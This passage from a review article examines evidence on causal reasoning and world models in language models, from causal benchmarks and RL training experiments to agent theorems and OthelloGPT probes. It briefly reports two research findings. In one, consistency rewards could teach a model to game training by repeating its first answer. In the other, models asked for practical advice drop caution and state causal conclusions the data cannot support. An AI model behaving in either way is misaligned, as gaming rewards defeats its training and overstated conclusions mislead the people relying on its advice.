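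How often this happens in ordinary language models is much less certain. The macros in the letter grammar and the circuits merged a few steps under a small set of rules, and the same macros were useful repeatedly. In real mathematics, a new combination may help with only a few problems in a large training set, so RL has few chances to reinforce it. Sun and colleagues warn that mixed training sets can drown out this kind of learning, because a hard problem may need hundreds or thousands of training steps.

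Their own tests suggest how far the learning might extend. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Features such as gravity and a moving container appeared in separate training problems. After RL, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two such features, up from almost none before. But it still failed nearly all problems that depended on a different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

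## Questions about cause and effect with computable answers

Many causal questions have a right answer that a program can calculate, so researchers can use them to test Sans's claim that transformers lack causal reasoning. The program needs probabilities and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Researchers can generate thousands of these questions, vary the wording and use the answers to determine rewards in RLVR.

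A model can get a causal question right in three ways. It may recall that smoking causes cancer because its training text often says so. It may calculate the size of an effect from a graph and numbers in the question. Or it may work out what causes what from data or experiments. People often treat success or failure at one of these as evidence about the others, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

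### A treatment that seems to do harm

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with the same disease, 50 severely ill and 50 mildly ill. Its doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Mild | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| All | 50 | 29 (58%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |

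A treatment can help both severe and mild cases but look harmful overall because treated patients recover less often than untreated ones. This can happen when severity is a confounder: doctors mostly treat severe cases, and those patients do worse with or without treatment.

Let x stand for treatment, y for recovery and z for severity. The recovery rate among treated patients is a weighted average over the levels of severity:

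P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z)P(z | x).

The weights P(z | x) describe the patients the doctors chose to treat, 80 per cent of whom were severe, so the rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58 per cent. If the doctors treated everyone, they would be treating the hospital's whole mix of patients, so the weights should be P(z):

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z)P(z).

This is the adjustment formula. It gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70 per cent if everyone is treated and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 55 per cent if no one is. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although the rate among treated patients is 12 points lower than among untreated patients.

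The formula relies on two assumptions. Treatment must not change z, which holds if the doctors recorded severity before treatment. Severity must also be the only common cause of treatment and recovery, so that treated and untreated patients of equal severity are comparable.

We cannot tell from the numbers whether these assumptions hold. If the doctors had instead chosen patients at random and recorded severity a week after treatment, the same table would mean that the treatment made people severely ill. The plain comparison of 58 with 70 per cent would then be the right one. The same hundred records can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on the causal graph.

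### What a counterfactual question adds

A counterfactual question is about the same patients under different treatment, such as how many of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment. Since 80 per cent of them were severely ill, the answer is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 40 per cent. In fact 58 per cent recovered, so the treatment raised their recovery rate by 18 percentage points. That is more than the 15 points for patients in general, because the doctors mostly treated severely ill patients, who benefit more.

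Such a question is harder to answer about one person. Ben was severely ill, had no treatment and did not recover. Would treatment have saved him? Of every 100 severely ill patients, 50 recover with treatment and 30 without. If the treatment never harms anyone, it saves 20 of the 70 who would not recover without it, so Ben's chance is 29 per cent. If instead the 50 who recover with treatment and the 30 who recover without it are entirely different people, the treatment saves 50 of the 70, and Ben's chance is 71 per cent. Even a perfect experiment cannot show which case is true, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

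A single answer requires a rule for how recovery depends on each patient's hidden characteristics. With that rule, one can infer the characteristics from what actually happened (a step called abduction), then change the treatment while keeping those characteristics fixed, and finally predict the result.

### Recalling known causes

In 2023 Zečević and colleagues described language models as "causal parrots". Text is full of statements about causes, so a model that learns which words go together also learns which causal statements are usually true. It can then answer questions about interventions on familiar subjects even if it cannot work out an effect that nobody has written about.

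In the same year, Kıcıman and colleagues published much more favourable results. GPT-4 identified the cause in 97 per cent of pairs such as altitude and temperature, and scored 92 per cent on CRASS, a multiple-choice test of everyday counterfactuals. It beat statistical methods that analyse measurements on the pairs, though it saw only the names of the variables. This ability is useful to an analyst who has to draw a causal graph before calculating anything. But one would expect the same result from a model that only repeats its training text, since people have written a great deal about mountains and cold.

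Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built questions from BBC and Guardian articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read them. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, scored 99 per cent on an old causal test, COPA. It scored 76 per cent on the new questions and 69 per cent on a harder set with deliberately misleading options. A small Llama model scored 75, 62 and 57 per cent on the same three tests. Chi and colleagues concluded that the models could only retrieve causal knowledge, not derive it.

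The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests differ in more ways than age. GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions, so some may be unclear or harder. Claude scored 93 per cent on another fairly recent test, whose text ChatGPT wrote. News from 2024 also describes many familiar kinds of cause, so a model that answers three quarters of such questions correctly may be applying general knowledge to a new case.

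Chi and colleagues also argue that word order is a poor guide to causation, because sentences often mention effects before causes. A transformer is trained to predict each word from earlier ones, so this training does not guarantee causal understanding. It may still produce it, because a model can better predict what follows "because" if it has learned that the cause comes next.

### Calculating from a given graph: CLadder

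Jin and colleagues built CLadder in 2023 to separate reasoning from recall. Each question contains a short story, a description of what causes what and some probabilities, and requires a yes or no answer. A program computes the correct answer. The questions cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Some stories have causes that contradict common sense, and others use nonsense names for the variables, such as "zory" affecting "gwet".

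GPT-4 scored 62 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. A prompt that took it through the formal method step by step raised its score to 70. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) used a similar prompt to test two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on all 10,112 questions.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4, guided (2023) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 83 | 91 | 94 |
| Doing | 67 | 77 | 90 |
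| Imagining | 62 | 68 | 72 |
| Commonsense stories | 69 | 78 | 85 |
| Nonsense words | 72 | 77 | 83 |
| All questions | 70 | 78 | 84 |

The reasoning models scored at most two points lower on questions with nonsense words, so they were not mainly recalling known causes. When the two models criticised each other's answers, their overall scores rose to 87 and 89 per cent. Three trained graduate students scored 95 per cent on a sample of 100 questions.

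Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that the latest reasoning models regularly score above 90 per cent, but argue that these scores reveal little about causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions about average effects give the recovery rate, or its equivalent, with and without the treatment, and ask whether the treatment helps. A model can nearly always answer these correctly by comparing the two numbers and ignoring the graph, although this shortcut would give the wrong answer in the hospital example.

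To test how far such shortcuts go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It scored 87 per cent. They also fine-tuned four language models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models initially scored 52 to 64 per cent, but after 16,000 examples all four scored above 94 per cent, including one with only 3 billion parameters. CLadder has been public since 2023 and widely copied, so newer models may have learned its patterns in training.

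They then removed the background and the graph from the questions. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Models that did well on CLadder also performed no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar wording.

The random forest result shows only that shortcuts exist, because the forest was trained on labelled CLadder questions and a language model may not have been. The experiment without the graph casts more doubt on CLadder as a test. A model with no graph might reasonably guess that there is no confounder and compare the two rates, so its success would not show that it had memorised anything. But if this guess nearly always works, the test cannot show that the model understands confounding. Scores above 90 per cent are therefore poor evidence of good causal reasoning, although they are compatible with it.

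In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) altered questions from CLadder and three other tests, for example by adding an assumption that overrides an earlier statement. Scores fell on all four tests as the changes required more reasoning, so the models tested did not fully meet the standard that reasoning should survive changes of content.

### Caliper: familiar words and causal structure

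In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured how much models depend on familiar words. They replaced the variables in CLadder's commonsense stories with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ but kept the numbers and causal structure. On questions about doing, the average accuracy of nine large models fell from 64 to 57 per cent. Five small models lost slightly more on these questions but nothing on questions about seeing. The small models lost the most accuracy on stories with well-known causes, dropping 21 points on vaccines and 12 on smoking. This is good evidence that the models got some answers right by relying on the words themselves.

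But the method also damaged some questions. In one printed example, freckles become X₃ in the data and X₂ in the question, so the question no longer matches the numbers. In another, "drinking" becomes a placeholder while "drink" remains. Yu and Zhou concede that some phrases became ungrammatical, but they argue that bad grammar should also have hurt results on CLadder's nonsense stories, where the same replacement made no difference. However, the small models used for that check were already close to chance on those stories, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

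They also ran the test on CRASS and e-CARE, a test of everyday causes, and replaced every noun. The large models fell from 92 to 62 per cent on CRASS and from 81 to 63 on e-CARE. These tests give no graph or probabilities, so answering them requires knowledge of the things they mention. For example, nobody can tell whether anything broke when "the X₁ dropped the X₂". The result shows that such tests mostly measure knowledge, so GPT-4's 92 per cent on CRASS in 2023 is limited evidence of reasoning.

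All these models had to answer without writing any reasoning steps. DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned before answering, lost 3 points on CLadder and about 15 on each of the other tests, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Together with Vamosi's results on nonsense words, this suggests that written reasoning makes models less dependent on familiar words when a question contains everything needed to answer it.

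### Training on causal questions with reward

Lu, Zhao and colleagues removed the stories altogether in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (December 2025). Each question gave a randomly generated causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables, with every probability needed to describe the system, and asked for one probability. An answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true value, so guessing rarely worked. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from a single rung, then tested them on questions about new systems from all three rungs.

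One group of models was trained with GRPO. They wrote out their reasoning and earned most of their reward for a correct answer and the rest for the right format. Another group was trained with supervised learning to give the correct probability without writing out any steps.

| Model size | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | Rungs not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised | No advantage for RL |
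| 7 billion | RL | RL | Supervised | RL |
| 32 billion | RL | RL | Supervised | RL |

The first three columns of results show which method did better when training and test questions came from the same rung. For the two larger models, RL did better than supervised training on seeing and doing, and it also generalized better to other rungs. Its advantage was clearest on the more complex questions, and models trained with RL more often gave exact answers where the supervised models' answers were only close.

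Questions about doing were easier here than questions about seeing, the reverse of the usual order. In the hospital example, learning that a patient was treated makes it more likely that the patient was severely ill, so answering a question about seeing requires reasoning backwards from treatment to severity. Deciding to treat a patient doesn't change how likely the patient is to be severely ill, so only the consequences of treatment have to be worked out. Questions about doing are normally harder because they require knowledge of the causes, but these questions supplied that knowledge.

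After RL, the larger models more often calculated probabilities one variable at a time instead of writing out every combination of values. Suppose ten binary variables form a chain, each affecting the next, and the question asks for the probability of the last. Writing out every combination takes 2⁹ = 512 products of ten numbers each, while working along the chain takes nine steps with two products each. RL also led the larger models to make fewer conceptual errors, such as treating an intervention as an observation. Another language model, o4-mini, classified these errors, and its classifications matched those of one of the researchers in 25 of 30 checks.

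The models tried to calculate step by step before training, and RL made all but the smallest better at it, which fits the evidence that RL works on abilities already present. The smallest model's calculations were almost never right, so they received little reward, and after RL it mostly stopped calculating and just stated an answer.

RL also failed on counterfactuals at every model size. A standard method is to draw the graph twice, once for what happened and once for what might have happened, with the same hidden factors feeding both copies. In the solutions Lu and colleagues read, no model used this or any other method to infer the hidden factors, before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt barely helped.

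The comparison gives RL one advantage, because the RL models, unlike the supervised ones, could write out their working. On questions about seeing and doing, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it wrote out its steps without extra training than when it had supervised training but wrote no steps. Some of RL's lead over supervised training therefore came from the steps themselves.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on causal questions also improved its performance on four other causal tests. One of the four was CLadder, so Clarke and colleagues' objection could apply to that part of the result.

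### Counterfactuals about computer programs

RL did better on counterfactuals in an experiment with short computer programs. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) wrote functions that depend on a known input x and a hidden number r. In one, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the function returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

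Suppose the function returned 23 for x = 20. What would it have returned for x = 10?

1. Abduction: 20 + r = 23 gives r = 3. The other branch would have returned at least 100, so no other value fits.
2. Intervention: set x to 10 and keep r = 3.
3. Prediction: the function returns 3 − 10 = −7.

If the question states that r is 3, the model can skip the first step and only has to work out the effect of an intervention. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many supposed tests of counterfactual reasoning hide nothing and therefore test interventions instead. Strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25 to 40 per cent lower when r was hidden. Part of that drop may come from extra work, because when several values of r fit the same output, the model must list every possible answer.

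They trained Qwen models on functions with simple "if" and "else" branches. The supervised models imitated written solutions from a stronger reasoning model, so the comparison with RL is fairer than in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the share of questions for which the 7-billion-parameter model got the complete set of answers right.

| Test functions | Before training | Supervised | RL |
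|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

The gains from RL also carried over to arithmetic word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unstated service fee, while those from supervised training did not. These problems, on subjects such as party catering, differ substantially in content from the program code used in training. But the 8 per cent score on loops is still very low, and the model that wrote the solutions for supervised training scored 63 per cent. On the kind of function used in training, the smallest model scored 44 per cent after supervised training and 20 per cent after RL.

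RL models most often followed the three steps in the right order, according to o4-mini's grading, and many of their remaining errors were in the calculations. Vashishtha and colleagues count trying every possible value of r as a failure of strategy. That seems harsh when r has only seven possible values, since checking them all is a valid way to do abduction.

RL worked here because the model could already solve 14 per cent of problems of the training type, which gave it successes to learn from, and because it could find a hidden number by trying a few values. Lu and colleagues' counterfactual problems, on which RL failed, involved up to 30 relevant variables and required probabilities accurate to two decimal places. RL may have failed there because the calculations were long and early successes too few, rather than because the problems were counterfactual.

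Researchers can reward consistency when correct answers are scarce. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, change one of its facts and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should match. Rewarding a match can teach a model simply to repeat its first answer, and Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this.

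### Causal simulators that grow

Answers to counterfactual questions about the real world can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) therefore had language models write artificial causal systems as Python programs. Running a program gives the right answer to any causal question about its system.

A model adds variables to the system one at a time. For each one, it plans the change from a summary of the existing system and then writes the new code, and a program checks that the whole system still runs. Writing a large system all at once failed more often than this. The same approach helped a small model turn written knowledge into a program. For a clinical scale of stroke severity, the model succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, compared with 20 of 100 when it wrote the program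 all at once.

Astorga and colleagues gave the variables meaningless four-letter names, so a model could not recall their causes. They also had models translate the programs into ordinary language, which produced written questions with known answers. During training, a model usually had to predict every variable in the system, because a single one was too easy to guess.

They report that training on these systems, with rewards for correct answers, improved results on unfamiliar medical material and on tests built by other researchers. Training on small systems before larger ones helped further. One model improved by training on systems it wrote itself, and trained models outperformed larger untrained ones from the same family. These gains cannot come from remembering particular causes, but they also do not show that a model can discover causes, because the question always describes the whole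 system.

### Finding causes from data or by acting

Jin and colleagues also built Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about when correlations justify a causal conclusion. Suppose A and B are correlated, and so are B and C, but A and C are independent. If there are no other variables and the correlations reflect the causal graph, B must be a common effect of A and C. If B caused both A and C, or passed an influence from one to the other, they would normally be correlated too. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a conclusion counts as valid only if the correlations determine the causal structure.

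Early language models scored close to chance. Fine-tuning raised their scores, but they failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did considerably better, using roughly 4,000 and 8,000 tokens per question. This is progress on the logic of causal discovery, but the questions included the correlations, which a scientist would have to estimate from noisy data.

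In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave AI agents tables of data to analyse with code, each with a newly invented story that implied a causal graph. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water soaks into the ground affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody measured it, so adjusting for the measured variables cannot remove the confounding. When the data and the story cannot settle a question, the right response is to decline to answer.

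The test included 34 tasks with a definite answer, which was sometimes to decline, and others that asked for estimates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 96 per cent on the 34 over three runs, compared with 81 per cent for the next best, Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of only about five questions. GPT-6 Astra's typical error on numerical answers was also among the smallest. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for these results because the stories and data were new. Changing only the story and the variable names made little difference. This is the strongest evidence here that a current model can apply causal methods to unfamiliar problems. However, the agent had to read the causal graph out of the story, so the test does not measure whether it can discover one from scratch.

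A model that can recognise weak causal evidence may not point out the weakness. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models data from companies that had adopted AI. The data showed correlations but could not establish a cause. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 92 to 100 per cent of cases when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when asked for practical advice on the same figures. A single follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the caution back in at least 71 per cent of the cases. Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful suppresses the caution, though the experiment did not compare different kinds of training.

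None of these tests let a model choose an intervention in the system it was studying and observe the result. A model could in principle learn to do this from records of other people's experiments. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues showed that agents trained only by watching an expert run experiments could then run useful experiments themselves on new causal systems. A base model could perhaps learn this from the accounts of experiments in its training text, but it would still have to intervene to find causes that no existing record reveals.

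## Whether success at prediction or at goals requires a model of the world

A system that keeps choosing well while its surroundings change seems to need some knowledge of how those surroundings work. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that make this precise. If an agent does well enough after enough different changes, or at enough different goals, one can work out a model of its environment from its choices alone. This supports the third step of Silver and colleagues' argument, that an agent which maximises reward in a complex world must have the abilities needed to do so. But experiments show that networks trained only to predict can do so extremely well without learning the underlying causes.

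### Adapting to change requires a causal model

Regret is how much worse an agent does, on average, than the best possible agent. If U is the payoff and a policy is a rule for choosing actions, then

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret after each of a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

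A simple bet shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet, winning 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. We want to use its bets to find p, the probability that the lawn is wet after someone turns on the sprinkler.

1. We turn on the sprinkler and tell the agent. It bets on "wet".
2. We dry the lawn, cover it and tell the agent. It bets on "dry".
3. We let a random device choose between the two, with probability q for the sprinkler. The agent knows q but not what the device chose. The lawn is now wet with probability qp, so "wet" is the better bet when qp is above 1/2.
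4. We vary q and note where the agent changes its bet. At that point qp = 1/2, so p = 1/(2q).

If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. We can repeat this with the sprinkler turned off, and if the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn. Richens and Everitt extend the method from variable to variable until they have the causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects the payoff, including things the agent never observes.

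With a perfect agent, the method recovers the model exactly in almost all environments. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 points could change its bet anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so we could only say that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the method may miss weak causal links.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must do well after any change that fixes or shifts any of the relevant variables, and after any random mixture of such changes. No single decision can be best in every case, since otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything. The agent's decision must also not affect the things that determine the payoff, just as the bet doesn't affect the lawn. This covers tasks like diagnosis but excludes most RL tasks, in which actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result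 can be extended to those RL tasks. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed, but this only makes its job easier, so an agent that has to find out for itself needs at least as much knowledge.

The theorem also implies a limit on what training can achieve. The hospital records in the previous section fitted two causal graphs that called for opposite decisions. An agent trained only on such records cannot tell which graph is right, so no training method can make its regret reliably low after every change. Richens and Everitt say that training for reward across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this incentive does not make a simple reward signal enough to learn one.

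### Reaching many goals requires a predictive model

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions change the environment. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the chances of moving between states never change. A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

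The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. Some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is a proportional form of regret.

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: open the door on at most r of ten pushes, or open it on more than r. The second option gets harder as r rises, so a robot that always picks the likelier option will at some point switch to the first. If each push works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent and the chance of more than seven is 38 per cent, so the robot switches at r = 7. From that switch we can infer that the true chance that a push works is between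 about 0.64 and 0.74. More pushes give a narrower range. Richens and colleagues show that we can tell from the agent's actions which option it is pursuing.

They prove that the estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.2 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an equally accurate model if it can handle goals of up to 901 steps. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, the first agent's error could be 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so its model need not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

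In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

The requirement for a world model does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. To choose between two doors, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to open, not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, even if the agent chooses perfectly.

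Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the claim to agents that cannot observe their whole environment; the 2025 paper listed the exclusion of such agents as its main limitation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* presents related theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

### What the theorems leave open

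Both theorems establish what a capable agent must contain. They don't establish that training on reward will produce such an agent, which is the fourth step of Silver and colleagues' argument and the one that critics dispute. They also don't establish that any current language model meets the conditions. Nobody has shown that a language model has a low failure rate on every goal of this kind, even in a small environment.

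The word "contain" also has a weak meaning here. A huge table that listed the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem, because one could calculate the probabilities from it, even though the table would make no predictions. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. It therefore does not establish whether an agent meets the third standard for reasoning, that internal steps produce the answer.

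The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at a variety of goals. A robot rewarded only for reaching the kitchen could memorise a route, and its choices would reveal little about the rest of the house. A small set of either-or goals is enough for the proof, however, so Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a suitable set of simple tasks could give an agent the knowledge it needs for many others.

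They take the result as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, as LeCun proposes. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that developers do not need to build in a world model because any agent that becomes general enough will acquire one.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network learns from prediction alone. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be a week or six months later. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

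Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. A simple statistical method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples.

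They also fine-tuned the network on the sizes of forces in thousands of systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same program found Newton's law all five times when it was given predictions from the simple method.

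Missing information doesn't explain the network's failure to recover Newton's law. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the size of the force can't be calculated from the orbit alone. But in the first test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each system so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. For the second test, they included two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again did not recover Newton's law. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

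In one test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the path of a planet and the force at ten points along it, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

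### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Predicting an orbit does not require Newton's law, since Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with no notion of gravitational force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it sees.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the original failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. From the trained network's internal code, Liu and colleagues could read a bin's position with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone forces that depend on them.

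Liu and colleagues instead gave their own transformers exact coordinates. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the team added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the transformers to correct errors. The team then varied how many past positions a transformer could use, and measured how well they could read forces and the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity.

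| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

Newton's laws determine an orbiting body's next position from its last two. If r₁ and r₂ are those positions, a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)². A network that sees only two positions therefore benefits from calculating the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which predicts better than calculating the force because noise affects it less.

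This refutes the idea that transformers cannot represent Newtonian forces. It also shows that training for accurate prediction doesn't favour the deeper explanation, since the networks learned about forces most precisely when the researchers withheld the information that made ellipses easy to fit. Two differences between the studies limit this as a reply to Vafa and colleagues. The simulated suns all had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. And Liu and colleagues read forces from the networks' internal activity but did not test whether the networks could use them in a new task, which the original network could not do.

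### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change many squares, so working out which moves are legal requires keeping track of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. The network, OthelloGPT, has 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, small programs for extracting a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and the probes could recover the contents of the board.

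They then changed the network's internal board by altering its activity so that a probe would read, for example, a white disc instead of a black one. The network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the internal board helps produce the answer, as the third standard requires. It also counts against Sans's view that transformers lack any mechanism for inference, at least if inference includes working out legal moves from an unseen board.

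*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the first probes were complex enough to have worked out the board themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, had largely answered this concern. It showed that a much simpler linear probe works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and that adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity can change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board. The new labels make sense because both players follow the same rules, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules.

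A probe can also score well because the input itself reveals the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe's score with a floor, the score one could get from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the Othello one, and found that some of their claims held up while the input text largely explained others. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models and found that all of them learned the board layout.

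### One model or many rules of thumb

*MetaOthello* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" in two senses. It can mean an internal representation of the current state, such as the board position, or a means of predicting how the state will change, which is the sense used in the DeepMind theorems. The probes and edits show that OthelloGPT has the first kind. It is less certain whether OthelloGPT has coherent rules for updating the board.

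In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues described OthelloGPT's rules as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many special cases. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves. Both descriptions could be right, because a large collection of special cases could keep a board up to date. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds evidence that the codes for different squares share a structure, which suggests that the network's representation of the board is more unified than 64 separate facts would be.

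Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to about 7 per cent near the end. They could use the network's internal activity to distinguish legal from illegal moves and to tell what kind of rule an illegal move broke. The network therefore contains information about the rules, but they leave open whether it uses that information to choose moves.

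What a network learns about Othello depends heavily on its training games. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vafa and others with a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. It predicted legal moves almost perfectly in ordinary play. But when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games contained illegal moves. It also sometimes classified a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. Random play tests many more of the rules than expert play, because experts avoid most legal moves. A network can therefore predict expert games well without learning what happens after the moves experts never make.

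Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned an Othello-trained transformer on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. It scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as a transformer with no Othello training. It was worse than that transformer at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84), and most often confused boards with the same legal moves. Training had rewarded it for predicting the next move, which depends less on separating boards that allow the same moves.

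Another of their results is more favourable to the network. When they fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained transformer. The answer depends on the board and not directly on which moves are legal, so the network must have learned something about the board that it could use for a new task.

The researchers also tried a much simpler world, a line of five positions on which an agent can move left or right or stay put. Every network always predicted a legal move. But when the networks had to learn arbitrary labels for the positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for consistency, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78. Architecture therefore affects what a network learns from the same data, as critics of transformers maintain, though the difference was one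 of degree.

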